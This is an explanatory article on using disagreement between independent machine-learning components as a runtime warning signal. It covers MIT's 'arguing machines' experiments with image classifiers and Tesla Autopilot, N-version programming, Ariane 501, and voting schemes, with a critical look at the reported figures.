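# Disagreement between independent AI systems as a runtime warning signal

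## What a runtime monitor does, and why compare two systems

A runtime monitor is a part of a system that watches another part during operation and raises an alarm when the other part's output may be unsafe to use. One way to monitor a machine-learning system is to give the same input to two or more models, each of which performs the whole task, and treat a difference between their outputs as a warning. The primary system's decision is normally the one used, and engineers add the secondary system to check it. A rule called the arbitrator sets how the difference is measured and when the alarm is raised. Between 2017 and 2019, researchers at MIT tried this under the name "arguing machines" on image classification and on Tesla's Autopilot, with a person stepping in when the systems differed.

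### Why a model's own confidence is a poor alarm

Ordinary software often fails visibly. A program crashes or a sensor stops sending data, and a short set of rules can catch it. But a neural network that mistakes a truck for a plane returns "plane" in the same format as when it is right. The correct answer is often unavailable at runtime, as *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) notes in a review of 136 studies. Looking inside the network helps little because it is a black box. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) explains that such a network has too many variables for people to follow its inner workings.

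In most classifiers, the network computes a score for each possible class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The largest is treated as the model's confidence. If the model is well calibrated, answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and the same holds at every other confidence level. But good calibration on familiar inputs does not guarantee good calibration on unfamiliar ones, and Mohseni and colleagues warn that a deep network's prediction probability does not fully represent its uncertainty.

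There is a mathematical reason for this in ReLU networks, a very common family whose units output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input on unchanged. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that these classifiers almost always give high-confidence predictions far from their training data. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into regions, and within each region its scores follow a linear formula. If an input is multiplied by an ever larger number *t*, it eventually stays inside a single region. From then on, each score changes linearly with *t*, and the gap between the top two scores normally widens without limit, so confidence rises as the input moves away from the training data. For example, if two classes have scores 2*t* and *t*, the confidence in the leading class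 is 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)), which is 73% at *t* = 1, 99.3% at *t* = 5 and 99.995% at *t* = 10.

Pixel values are bounded, so a photograph can be only so far from the training data. The argument therefore explains a tendency in image classifiers but does not predict what one will do with a particular odd photograph. Hein and colleagues trained image networks to give low confidence far from the data, and report that accuracy on the original task held up. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class whose score comes to dominate those of the real classes as the input moves away from the data. Both methods require changing the model, so an engineer who can see only the inputs and outputs of a finished product cannot use them.

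AI systems often receive inputs unlike their training data. Distribution shift is a change between the inputs used in training and those received in use, as when a camera ages or a car drives into its first snow. An out-of-distribution input is one of a kind that the training data did not contain. Naveed and colleagues distinguish drift in the inputs from "concept drift", a change in the relation between an input and its right answer. If a bank redefines what counts as a suspicious payment, a classification that was correct yesterday can become an error even though the payments look the same as before.

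A model can also have good reason to be unsure about a familiar input. A photograph of a speed sign may be so blurred that 30 and 80 look identical. Further training would not settle which it is, and the correct confidence is 50% in each. This uncertainty comes from noisy data and is called aleatoric. If the photograph is sharp but the sign is from a country missing from the training set, the uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge (epistemic), and more examples would remove it. A single confidence figure does not distinguish the two cases, and it may well be 99% in the second.

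The main reason to add a second model is that it may help catch inputs the training data don't cover. Two separately built models should both have learned any answer that the data settle, but each fills gaps in the data in its own way, so their guesses may differ there. The models can also disagree when the input itself is unclear, because each must still pick an answer. A disagreement alone therefore doesn't show whether the cause was a gap in the training data or an unclear input.

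### Four possible outcomes

Engineers have long checked systems against redundant sources of observation. According to Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, this is hard for tasks like computer vision because there is no straightforward alternative to deep networks. So the second source generally has to be another network, which has its own failings. On a task with exactly one right answer, two components can produce four outcomes.

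| Outcome | Outputs | Alarm? | What the arbitrator can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | Same | No | Nothing for certain |
| One right, one wrong | Different | Yes | At least one error |
| Both wrong, in different ways | Different | Yes | At least one error |
| Both wrong, in the same way | Same | No | Nothing for certain |

When a question has only one right answer, disagreement between two systems proves that at least one is wrong, but not which one. If only the secondary system is wrong, the alarm interrupts a primary system that was working correctly. For anyone relying on the primary system's answer, this is a false alarm. A miss is an error that raises no alarm. With this comparison, a miss happens only when both systems give the same wrong answer, which is called a shared error.

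Agreement proves nothing, because from outside a shared error looks exactly like two correct answers. It can still be evidence, and McAllister, Sun and Vouk (1987), in *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces*, worked out how much. They calculated the probability that an output is correct given that several program versions agree on it. Let each of two versions be right with probability *p*, let the task have *r* possible outputs, and assume that the versions fail independently and that every wrong output is equally likely. Both are right with probability *p*². Both give the same wrong output with probability (1 − *p*)²/(*r* − 1). The chance that an agreed answer is correct is therefore

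*p*² / [*p*² + (1 − *p*)²/(*r* − 1)].

If two versions are each right 90% of the time and there are ten possible outputs, about 0.14% of the answers they agree on are wrong. With only two possible outputs the figure is 1.2%, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question must match, so the third row of the table cannot occur. In both cases the arbitrator raises an alarm on nearly a fifth of all inputs. When versions are weak, agreement can make an answer less likely to be right. If each is right 40% of the time on a yes-or-no question, an agreed answer is right only 31% of the time. McAllister and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the probability that an agreed answer is right approaches 1 as versions are added only if *p* exceeds 1/*r*.

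This result depends mostly on the assumptions. If the two 90%-accurate versions always failed on the same inputs with the same wrong output, the monitor would never raise an alarm and 10% of the agreed answers would be wrong, exactly as with one version alone. McAllister and colleagues describe a milder form of the problem, in which one wrong output is much more likely than the rest, so a task with many possible outputs behaves like a task with few. Evidence from separately written programs also makes the independence assumption doubtful.

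### When several outputs are acceptable

Steering has no single right answer. One driver turns the wheel four degrees into a bend and another five, and both stay in the lane. A difference between two steering commands does not by itself prove an error. An arbitrator therefore needs a tolerance, because it would warn constantly if it flagged every difference.

In some cases, a tolerance makes it possible again to prove an error from disagreement. If any two acceptable commands lie within, say, three degrees of each other, then a gap of more than three degrees means that at least one command is unacceptable. But the comparison can then miss errors that only one system makes, as well as errors that both share. Two commands may differ by only one degree, too little to trigger a warning, even though one keeps the vehicle in its lane and the other does not.

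Sometimes the acceptable commands are far apart. A car can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and two systems that both work correctly may choose opposite sides. A tolerance wide enough to allow both would also allow almost any command in between, including driving straight into the obstacle. In such cases, a large difference shows that there is more than one acceptable choice, which may be worth a warning, but it no longer proves that a system made a mistake.

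Two correct outputs can also differ on tasks that seem to have one right answer. Dario and colleagues tested a network that draws a box around a runway in a photograph taken during landing. They counted a box as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least 70% of the total area the two covered. Two correct boxes can therefore differ noticeably, and an arbitrator has to allow for that.

### Why a copy is no check

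The simplest second system would be a duplicate of the first. This protects against random breakdowns, because two working units rarely fail at the same moment. It doesn't protect against a design mistake, as the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5 (Flight 501) showed on 4 June 1996.

The rocket carried two inertial reference systems, with identical hardware and software, which measured its attitude and movement. One was active, and the other ran alongside it, ready to take over if the on-board computer detected a failure. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to code reused from Ariane 4. The code aligned the measuring platform before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds of flight, when it no longer served any purpose. One of its values depended on horizontal velocity, which was far higher early in Ariane 5's flight than in Ariane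 4's. Converting that value to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767, caused an error, and the specification required the processor to shut down.

The backup unit stopped first, and the active unit stopped for the same reason one data cycle later, at most 72 milliseconds. The active unit sent out a diagnostic pattern, which the on-board computer interpreted as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits, and the rocket broke up. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board blamed a culture that had prepared only for random hardware failures, and observed that the shutdown had switched off two healthy units. The European Space Agency's summary of the findings, *Ariane 501* (1996), attributes the loss to specification and design errors in the software and adds that the inquiry did not fault the system's architecture.

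The backup was there to take over from the active unit, and the inquiry describes no comparison of their outputs, so V88 is not an example of a disagreement alarm failing to sound. Comparing the outputs would have revealed little anyway, because both units were running the same arithmetic on the same motion. Two copies of a neural network with the same internal numbers and no random step give the same output for every input. Their disagreement rate, the share of inputs on which two components give different outputs, is therefore zero however often they are wrong. A useful secondary system needs to differ from the first in some way, such as its training data, design or sensor.

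Software engineers had been pursuing that idea for almost two decades before V88. In 1977 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis introduced N-version programming, in which separate teams independently write the same program from a common specification, preferably with different algorithms and programming languages. A supervising program runs all the versions, compares their results at agreed checkpoints and picks an output, usually by majority. Chen and Avizienis conjectured that independent effort would make identical faults much rarer. Cost was a constraint from the start, and McAllister and colleagues remark that such systems rarely had more than three versions. Three is also the smallest number that allows a majority to outvote a faulty version. With two, the supervisor can detect a difference but cannot settle it by vote, and the same limit applies to a primary system with a single secondary.

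### What an alarm may mean

People who build monitors use the word "alarm" for at least three claims: that the answer is wrong, that the input is unfamiliar, or that the situation is dangerous. These claims are easy to confuse, and a monitor that detects one of these conditions well may detect the others poorly.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines a model's scope as the set of inputs it answers correctly, and argues that a runtime monitor should aim to reject everything outside it. Whether an answer is wrong depends on the model that gave it, whereas whether an input is unfamiliar depends only on the training data, and the line between familiar and unfamiliar is vague. In the paper's example, a network classified photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. It was right on 93.7% of the original test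 images, 80.4% after a moderate increase in brightness, and 55.2% and 37.9% after two further steps. There is no clear step at which the images became unfamiliar. A monitor that rejected every image at the 80.4% step would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one, while a monitor that accepted all the originals would let through errors on 6.3% of them.

Guérin and colleagues then asked how many errors a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would catch. They could simulate this detector because they knew which test images came from outside the training distribution. When the unfamiliar images showed classes the network had never learned, the detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most tests, because those errors occurred on familiar images. It did worse when the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened or pixelated versions of familiar ones, or had been altered to fool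 the network. The share of errors it misses depends on the proportion of unfamiliar inputs. These may be rare in ordinary use, in which case more of the errors would occur on familiar inputs and a perfect detector would miss a larger share.

Whether a situation is dangerous depends on the surroundings and on what the system does next. A network can correctly recognise a child running into the road, possibly in a familiar kind of image, when the situation is dangerous, and it can harmlessly mistake one make of parked van for another. Dario and colleagues describe the safety monitors of traditional engineering as checking explicit safety properties that experts derive from a hazard analysis. Checking whether a system is still within the operating conditions engineers designed it for is a separate task, because performance may fall outside those conditions without putting anyone at risk.

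A difference between two outputs is most directly evidence of a wrong answer. If the task has only one right answer, the difference proves that at least one component has erred. It is less direct evidence of an unfamiliar input. Dario and colleagues recommend that monitors for unfamiliar inputs use only the input, because a signal from the model's features or outputs could come from either a strange input or a misreading of an ordinary one. Disagreement has the same ambiguity. To judge danger, an arbitrator would need information about the consequences of each output, since a ten-degree difference between two steering commands could be harmless in an empty car park but dangerous beside a lorry on a motorway.

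## The arguing machines experiments

The MIT group behind arguing machines was studying how people drive with partial automation. In *Arguing Machines*, Fridman, Jenik and Reimer (2017) compared Tesla's Autopilot with a neural network they had trained. They presented the second machine as a kind of redundancy, an "initial fallback" when the first has difficulty. A 2018 revision added an image-classification experiment and made human supervision its main focus. Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2019) published that version at a workshop of the computer-vision conference CVPR, with the driving results unchanged.

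The framework adds a human supervisor to the primary system, secondary system and arbitrator. The monitor's designer needs to see only the primary system's inputs and outputs, and the secondary system should be trained without interacting with the primary. If the two systems' outputs differ by more than a fixed threshold, the supervisor decides. Otherwise the primary system's decision stands. A lower threshold sends more cases to the supervisor and should leave fewer errors. None of this requires the manufacturer's cooperation, and Fridman and colleagues point out that such a monitor could be an after-market product for a car whose software is secret.

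### Two image classifiers

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. In its standard test, a network assigns each photograph to one of 1,000 categories. The primary system was ResNet-50 and the secondary was VGG-16, two well-known networks designed by other researchers. Both were trained on the same ImageNet images. The arbitrator raised an alarm whenever their top predictions differed, which happened on 11,645 of the 50,000 test images (23.3%).

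Fridman and colleagues recalculated the error by assuming that a person would classify all 11,645 of those images correctly, but no one reviewed them. For comparison, they made the same assumption about an equal number of randomly chosen images. They reported top-1 error, which counts an image as wrong if the network's first choice is wrong, and top-5 error, which counts it as wrong only if the right label is missing from the network's five highest-ranked choices.

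| Method | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 alone | 25.2% | 8.0% |
| VGG-16 alone | 29.0% | 10.1% |
| Both networks combined, no person | 24.4% | 7.8% |
| Person handles random images | 19.3% | 6.2% |
| Person handles disagreements | 10.7% | 2.8% |

Merging the two networks' predictions, the usual way to benefit from a second network, barely helped. Referring the disagreements to a person cut top-1 error by 14.5 percentage points. Random referral cut it by 5.9 points because a person who never errs was classifying nearly a quarter of the images. The other 8.6 points came from comparing the networks, which picked out images that ResNet-50 was unusually likely to get wrong.

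ResNet-50's first choice was wrong on 62.4% of the images that raised an alarm (the precision), and the alarms covered 57.6% of all its top-1 errors (the recall). The top-5 figures come first in the abstract. By that measure, recall is 64.6% but precision is only 22.2%, so in nearly four out of five referrals to a person, ResNet-50's top five labels already included the right one. Precision is lower because the arbitrator compares only first choices, and two networks can rank different labels first while both have the right one in their top five.

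The published figures also allow a fuller breakdown. ResNet-50 was wrong on 25.2% of the 50,000 images, or 12,600. The networks disagreed on 11,645 images, and ResNet-50 was wrong on 62.4% of these, or about 7,270. Its other 5,330 or so errors were among the 38,355 images on which the networks agreed, so VGG-16 must have given the same wrong label. The same subtraction for VGG-16 completes the breakdown.

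| Outcome | Images (approximate) | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 33,000 | No |
| Only ResNet-50 right | 4,400 | Yes |
| Only VGG-16 right | 2,500 | Yes |
| Both wrong, different labels | 4,800 | Yes |
| Both wrong, same label | 5,300 | No |

About 14% of the answers on which the two networks agreed were wrong. Fridman and colleagues call it "surprising and fascinating" that two networks with similar designs and identical training data fail so differently. The table also supports a more pessimistic reading, because on 42% of the images that ResNet-50 got wrong, VGG-16 chose the same wrong label out of 999 available, far more often than it would if the two failed independently.

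The table also shows how much the results depend on the person being flawless. VGG-16 was right in only about a fifth of the disagreements, so adopting its answer whenever the networks differ would increase the error. In about 41% of the disagreements neither network was right, and the person had to find the correct label among the other 998. If the person could choose only between the networks' two labels, and always picked the correct one when it was there, top-1 error would be about 20%. That is slightly worse than the 19.3% from referring images at random to someone who can supply any label.

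The 10.7% error rate is a best case, because real people also make mistakes, and probably more of them on the images that divide the networks. Some images divide the networks because they are blurred, or because they show two objects and the official label names only one. If the person is wrong on a fraction *h* of the referred images, total top-1 error is 10.7% + 23.3% × *h*. At *h* = 20%, total error is about 15%, which is still a large improvement on ResNet-50 alone.

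A perfect supervisor cannot reduce the error below that figure either. In the abstract of the 2018 revision, Fridman and colleagues claimed that disagreement is enough to "arbitrarily improve" accuracy, given human supervision, and they kept "arbitrarily" in the abstract on the workshop's listing page. They dropped it from the printed paper, where they claim only that accuracy improves. The weaker claim is right, because once the person has dealt with every disagreement, the only errors left are those the networks share, which the arbitrator cannot detect. Reducing the error further requires referring images on which the networks agree. If those were picked at random, reaching 5% error would mean referring about 64% of all the images. An arbitrator with access to both networks' confidence scores might choose better, but then the primary system would no longer be a black box that returns only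 an answer.

Random referral is also an easy baseline to beat. ResNet-50 gives a softmax confidence with every answer, so an engineer could have sent the person the 11,645 least confident answers without running a second network. The experiment doesn't include this comparison. That is fair for a sealed product, where the confidence scores wouldn't be available. But the test photographs were of the same kind as the training ones, and a network's own confidence should be most useful under those conditions. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the second network was worth running when the scores are available.

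### A network that learned from Autopilot

The driving experiment used the first generation of Tesla's Autopilot, which relied on a camera system from Mobileye. Autopilot steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road, ready to take over. The recordings came from the *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study* (2017), which followed people for over a year in their own cars and for a month in cars owned by MIT. Fridman and colleagues used 420 hours of Autopilot driving from 16 Teslas, or about 45 million video frames.

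Their secondary system was a fairly small network. Five convolutional layers, which pick out visual patterns, feed four further layers, the last of which outputs a single number, the steering angle. Most driving is straight ahead, so a network trained on all of it would learn to predict "straight" too often. The researchers therefore capped the number of frames from each one-degree band of steering angle between ten degrees left and ten degrees right. That left about 100,000 frames for training and 50,000 for validation.

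They also tried five forms of input. An ordinary colour picture has three layers, for red, green and blue. The most accurate network instead received three pictures of change, each made by subtracting an earlier frame from a later one. With *F*ₜ for the frame at time *t*, the input was

(*F*ₜ₋₂₀ − *F*ₜ₋₃₀, *F*ₜ₋₁₀ − *F*ₜ₋₂₀, *F*ₜ − *F*ₜ₋₁₀).

At 30 frames a second, this covers the last second of driving. Subtraction removes whatever stayed still in the picture and leaves what moved, such as lane markings. A single colour frame gave the least accurate steering of the five.

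The network was trained to predict the car's actual steering angle while Autopilot was in control, so the secondary system learned by imitating the primary. Fridman and colleagues count this as a benefit because nobody has to label the data by hand. It is also the weakest point of the design, because it means the two systems were not fully independent, even though they had separate software and different internal workings.

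If Autopilot regularly drifted towards the exit lane where a road divides, a network trained on recordings of that driving would learn to drift too, and the arbitrator would raise no alarm. If Autopilot swerved only once, because a strip of tar resembled a lane marking, the network might well steer straight on and trigger the alarm. The comparison is therefore better suited to catching Autopilot's unusual errors than the ones it makes regularly. Both systems also steered from a single forward camera, so low sun could blind both at once.

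In the team's demonstration video, *Arguing Machines: Tesla Autopilot vs Neural Network*, the presenter says that Autopilot is "by far the superior" of the two, so many of the disagreements were probably the network's mistakes. The alarm could still be useful if scenes the weaker system gets wrong also tend to be hard for the stronger one. The presenter interprets disagreement as a sign that the scene is visually challenging, but that claim needs separate evidence.

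### The disagreement function

The MIT group called its rule for comparing steering angles the disagreement function and kept it simple on purpose. It works as follows:

1. Take the steering angle from each system and limit it to the range from −10 to +10 degrees, so that 25 degrees counts as 10.
2. Divide by 10, which gives a number between −1 and 1.
3. Take the difference between the two numbers in each frame, and add up the differences over one second, or 30 frames.
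4. Raise an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold.

With *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ for the two scaled angles in frame *i*, the total is

*D* = |*a*₁ − *b*₁| + |*a*₂ − *b*₂| + … + |*a*₃₀ − *b*₃₀|.

The best threshold was 10, which corresponds to an average gap of about 3.3 degrees over 30 frames. If Autopilot steers at six degrees and the network at two for a second, *D* is 12 and the alarm sounds. With the network at three degrees instead, *D* is 9, which is too low to trigger the alarm. A ten-degree gap reaches the threshold in a third of a second.

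The vertical bars, which make every difference positive, are an assumption, because the paper says to sum the differences but doesn't mention their sign. Absolute differences are the sensible reading because, if the sum kept the signs, a network whose steering angle was five degrees left of Autopilot's for half a second and five degrees right for the next half second would score zero.

Limiting the angles can hide disagreement in sharp bends. If one system outputs 12 degrees and the other 40, both count as 10 and the measured difference is zero. This hardly matters on a motorway, where the wheel seldom turns that far, and the presenter of the video says that the comparison was meant for motorway conditions. On a tight slip road, the arbitrator could miss a disagreement large enough to take the car off the road.

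### What the 90.4% measures

Unlike ImageNet, the 420 hours of driving had no labels giving the correct answer, in this case the steering angle. The researchers instead used disengagements, the moments when Autopilot handed control to the driver or the driver took it, as a sign of trouble. They reasoned that a driver who takes over has probably become uncomfortable with what the car is doing. There were 6,500 disengagements, about one every four minutes.

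Fridman and colleagues tested whether disagreement could pick out these moments. They defined a disengagement period as the five seconds before a disengagement and the one second after it. They drew equal numbers of one-second windows from these periods and from the rest of the driving, then counted false alarms (alarms in ordinary windows) and misses (disengagement windows with no alarm). At a threshold of 10, the two error rates averaged 9.6%. Subtracting this average from 100% gives the paper's headline figure of 90.4%.

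The abstract of the 2019 version presents this as the ability to predict "90.4% of system disengagements", which is a different quantity. If the two error rates average 9.6%, they add up to 19.2%, and from that alone the share of disengagement windows caught could be anywhere between 80.8% and 100%. The test also scored windows, not disengagements, and each disengagement period offers several chances to raise an alarm. The even sampling also makes disengagements look far more common than they are. They take up about 2.6% of the driving (6,500 periods of six seconds in 420 hours), so most alarms on the road would be false if the two error rates are close to equal.

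Part of the score may not come from prediction. In the car, the researchers read Autopilot's steering from the vehicle's internal data network, which gives the wheel's position no matter who is turning it. The video shows the line for this signal moving as the presenter turns the wheel by hand, and the 2019 paper labels the signal's source "Autopilot or Human". So during the second after a disengagement, the arbitrator is comparing the neural network's steering with the driver's.

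The same can happen just before a disengagement, since turning the wheel is one way to switch Autopilot off. *Modeling Driver-Automation Interaction using A Naturalistic Multimodal Driving Dataset* (2022), an analysis of 98 trips by two drivers from the same MIT study, found that even small rotations of the steering wheel cause Autopilot to disengage. If a driver pulls the wheel to change lanes, its angle diverges from the network's, and Autopilot switches off a moment later. This would count as a success for the disagreement function, although it had only detected the driver's steering. A cleaner test, which the arguing machines paper does not report, would exclude the second before and the second after each disengagement and measure how much of the 90.4% remains.

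The abstract also says that human annotators had labelled the disengagements as challenging, but the body of the paper describes no annotation. It treats all 6,500 disengagements, whether the driver or Autopilot initiated them, as representative of scenes that a person handled better. For a later paper from the same group, *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, people reviewed 18,928 disengagements and identified 8,729 "tricky situations". If each situation belongs to a separate disengagement, 46% of the disengagements were tricky.

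Drivers often take over from Autopilot for reasons unrelated to its perception of the road. In *Takeover Context Matters*, Yang, McKerral and colleagues (2023) sorted 525 takeovers by how the car moved in the next ten seconds. The data came from eight drivers in the MIT study, and one co-author, Bryan Reimer, also worked on the arguing machines papers. In 324 takeovers, the car continued at motorway speed with little braking or steering. In about 42% of all 525, the car was on a slip road or a minor road within a minute, so many of these drivers may have been leaving the motorway. Only about 15% fell into the three groups that Yang and colleagues attribute mostly to unwanted actions by the assistance system in slow traffic, such as abrupt steering.

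This makes the 90.4% figure look suspiciously good. Two vision systems should have no particular reason to disagree just because the driver wants to take the next exit. They might disagree for sound reasons, since exits are visually awkward, with lane lines that split and merge, or the driver's own steering might explain the disagreement. The published results don't separate these explanations, and until someone does, the figure can't be taken as the rate at which disagreement detects hard scenes.

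Using disengagements as the target also means that a useful alarm can count as false. Suppose Autopilot edges towards a barrier while the driver is looking at a phone, then recovers by itself. The distracted driver needs an alarm at that moment, but it would count as false because nobody disengaged Autopilot. In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, the annotators judged that the driver had responded in good time in every tricky situation. A critical article by Edward Niedermeyer in The Drive, *MIT Study Showing High "Functional Vigilance" Among Autopilot Users*, attributes this partly to the choice of drivers. The study recruited Tesla owners through flyers, social networks and online forums, and it screened and trained the people who borrowed MIT's cars. Recordings of drivers who reacted in time cannot show that a warning would have helped a driver who didn't.

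### On the road

The group also built the monitor into a Tesla Model S. A dashboard webcam filmed the road at 30 frames a second, and a small onboard computer, an NVIDIA Jetson TX2, ran the network. A 23-inch screen above the centre console displayed both steering angles and showed the words "disagreement detected" when they differed by a large amount. The delay from camera to screen was under 200 milliseconds. A car at 108 km/h travels less than six metres in that time.

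An alarm takes longer than that because the arbitrator adds up differences over time. A steady gap of five degrees takes 20 frames, or two thirds of a second, to reach the threshold, and the car travels another 20 metres in that time. A gap of four degrees takes 25 frames. The driver must then notice the words, look up and decide what to do.

Fridman and colleagues drove the car in evening rush-hour traffic. They write that the system appeared to work reliably and helped to warn the driver of difficult situations "in multiple instances", but they give no count of alarms, false alarms or misses. According to the video, the drive was meant only to show the system running in real time, which it did. The warning text stayed on the screen and became redder as the gap between the two systems grew, and the presenter concedes that this made them look as if they were constantly disagreeing.

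The presenter suggests several other uses for the arrangement. When a person is steering, disagreement with the network might mean that the driver is distracted. A manufacturer could run a new steering system in the background alongside an established one and study where they disagree. The 2017 paper puts most emphasis on searching recorded driving for disagreements and using those scenes as training data, since difficult moments are rare in ordinary motorway driving. Its evaluations covered the network's steering accuracy and the prediction of disengagements. Neither involved retraining a system on such scenes, so the proposed benefit for training was untested.

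No other group appears to have published a replication of either experiment. The image experiment would be easy to repeat, since both networks and the test photographs are publicly available. Repeating the driving experiment would take the original recordings, or a car with first-generation Autopilot and many hours of driving. The 2017 paper describes its code and training data as public, but the description of the *Arguing Machines* video listed the code as "available soon". The later annotations offer the most direct way to test the abstract's claim, which is to compare the disagreement function's results on the disengagements that people judged tricky with its results on the rest.

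## Ways to arrange independent components

The MIT monitor compared two components and called a person when they differed. Engineers can also compare other things and respond to a mismatch in other ways. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) describes some systems in which an aggregator merges several models' outputs, and others in which a switch replaces a suspect output with a substitute. The substitute can be an output from conventional software, a fixed safe value, or the last output that passed the check. A person can do the checking or supply the substitute.

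| Arrangement | What enters | What the system compares | After a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair with a person | The same input to both components | The two outputs | A person decides |
| Vote | The same scene to three or more components | All the outputs | The majority's answer stands |
| Checker with a fallback | The same scene to a complex and a simpler component | The complex component's plan against safety limits | The simpler component takes over |
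| One model, several inputs | Different camera views, or altered copies of one image | The model's outputs for each | A vote or an alarm |
| Logging | Any of the above | Any of the above | The system saves the scene for later training |

### What can differ between components

The easiest way to get a second network is to train the same design again on the same data. Training starts from random internal numbers, so the second network ends up slightly different from the first. Several networks made this way form a deep ensemble, and gaps and labelling errors in the data affect all of them. Changing the architecture, as the MIT group did with ResNet-50 and VGG-16, doesn't remove these faults. Using different training data can remove some of them, but only if the data come from different sources. Two samples of the same motorway recordings will both lack snow if none of the recordings were made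 in snow. How independent models can be when they learn from the same data is an open problem, according to Ashmore and colleagues.

Different sensors give the components different evidence. A lidar measures distance with its own laser pulses, so it works in the dark, when a camera records little. But *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists common causes that can defeat a monitor, including a GPS signal that all the components depend on and situations that are difficult for several sensors at once.

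Builders can also have separate teams develop the components, as N-version programming requires. In *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, deVadoss and Artzt (2025) recommend varying the algorithms, hardware and training data, ideally with several vendors. Separate teams may still download the same public data and start from the same published network, which would make their components less independent.

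Two components probably differ most when one is learned and the other is hand-written. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a hand-written backup for a car's perception system. It groups lidar points into clusters and fits simple shapes to them, classifying rectangles as vehicles and cylinders as pedestrians. The method uses no training data, so gaps in such data can't affect it. It still has blind spots, since a person lying in the road may fit neither shape.

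### Voting can silence a warning

With three components, the system can use any answer that at least two of them give. If all three answers differ, the designer has to choose whether the system raises an alarm, gives no output or falls back on one component.

Voting and warning can lead to opposite responses to the same disagreement. deVadoss and Artzt imagine a car in which five modules judge an object on the road. Four classify it as a harmless plastic bag, while one mistakes it for a person and votes to brake. The car correctly drives on. If the object had been a person, the same vote would have overruled the only correct module. A monitor designed to warn would have the car slow down at any four-to-one split, even though it would then slow for some plastic bags. An engineer can also combine the two by using the majority's answer while still acting on the dissent.

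Their proposal borrows from Byzantine fault tolerance, a branch of computing that deals with components that may behave arbitrarily or maliciously. Tolerating *f* faulty modules takes 3*f* + 1 modules, or four to tolerate one. Three would be enough if a single trusted voter collected every output. The fourth is needed when the modules exchange messages among themselves, because a faulty one could send different answers to different peers. The calculation assumes that no more than *f* modules fail at once. An input that misleads three of the four modules breaks that assumption, regardless of how the modules communicate.

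### Coverage and certainty

How much can voting achieve with a given set of models? Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, build on two measures that Fumio Machida of the University of Tsukuba had proposed for classifiers in 2019. Coverage is the share of inputs that at least one version gets right. Certainty is the share that all versions get right. If *S* is the set of test inputs and *E*ᵢ is the set that version *i* gets wrong, then

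coverage = 1 − |*E*₁ ∩ *E*₂ ∩ … ∩ *E*ₙ| / |*S*|

certainty = 1 − |*E*₁ ∪ *E*₂ ∪ … ∪ *E*ₙ| / |*S*|

The vertical bars count the members of a set. The first formula subtracts the inputs that every version gets wrong, and the second subtracts those that any version gets wrong. Suppose three versions classify ten images:

| Images | Version A | Version B | Version C | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
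| 1 to 5 | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| 6 | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| 7 | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 8 | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 9 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong, or no majority |
| 10 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong, or no majority |

Coverage is 90% and certainty is 50%. Any rule that outputs the unanimous answer when there is one will get the first five images right, so it can't score below 50%. A rule that always chose a correct version when there was one would score 90%, the maximum, because no version has the right answer for image 10. Majority voting scores 80%, the same as version C alone.

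Adding a version can never lower coverage or raise certainty. A system with high coverage may still be inaccurate, because it has to select which version's output to use for each input.

Coverage limits any voting rule that picks one of the versions' answers. Nagao and Machida write that it limits every voting strategy, which is too strong for classifiers. Soft voting adds up the probabilities that the versions assign to each class, so it can produce an answer that no version ranked first. Suppose one network gives 50% to "cat" and 40% to "fox", and another gives 50% to "dog" and 40% to "fox". "Fox" wins the soft vote. If the animal is a fox, the combined answer is right, even though the coverage formula counts the image as lost.

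The two measures also set a minimum for the number of alarms. If a question has a single right answer, a right version and a wrong version will give different outputs, so the disagreement rate is at least coverage minus certainty, or 40% in the example. It rises to 50% if the wrong answers on image 10 differ from one another. In the MIT image experiment, coverage was about 80% and certainty about 66%. The disagreement rate was 23.3%, well above the 14-point gap, because the two networks often gave different wrong labels.

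### Comparing boxes instead of labels

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a label such as "car" or "person". Before an arbitrator can compare two lists, it has to work out which boxes refer to the same object. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area two boxes share as a fraction of the total area they cover, which was also used in the runway test. Nagao and Machida treated boxes as matching at 0.5 or more. Two boxes of equal size, aligned except that one is shifted sideways by a third of its width, score exactly 0.5.

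Once the system has grouped the matching boxes, it can apply one of three rules:

- The affirmative rule keeps an object if any detector reports it.
- The consensus rule keeps an object if at least half of the detectors report it.
- The unanimous rule keeps an object only if all of them do.

The affirmative rule keeps every detector's false detections, while the unanimous rule drops any real object that at least one detector misses. With two detectors, a detection by either one meets the consensus rule's threshold of half, so the consensus and affirmative rules give the same result.

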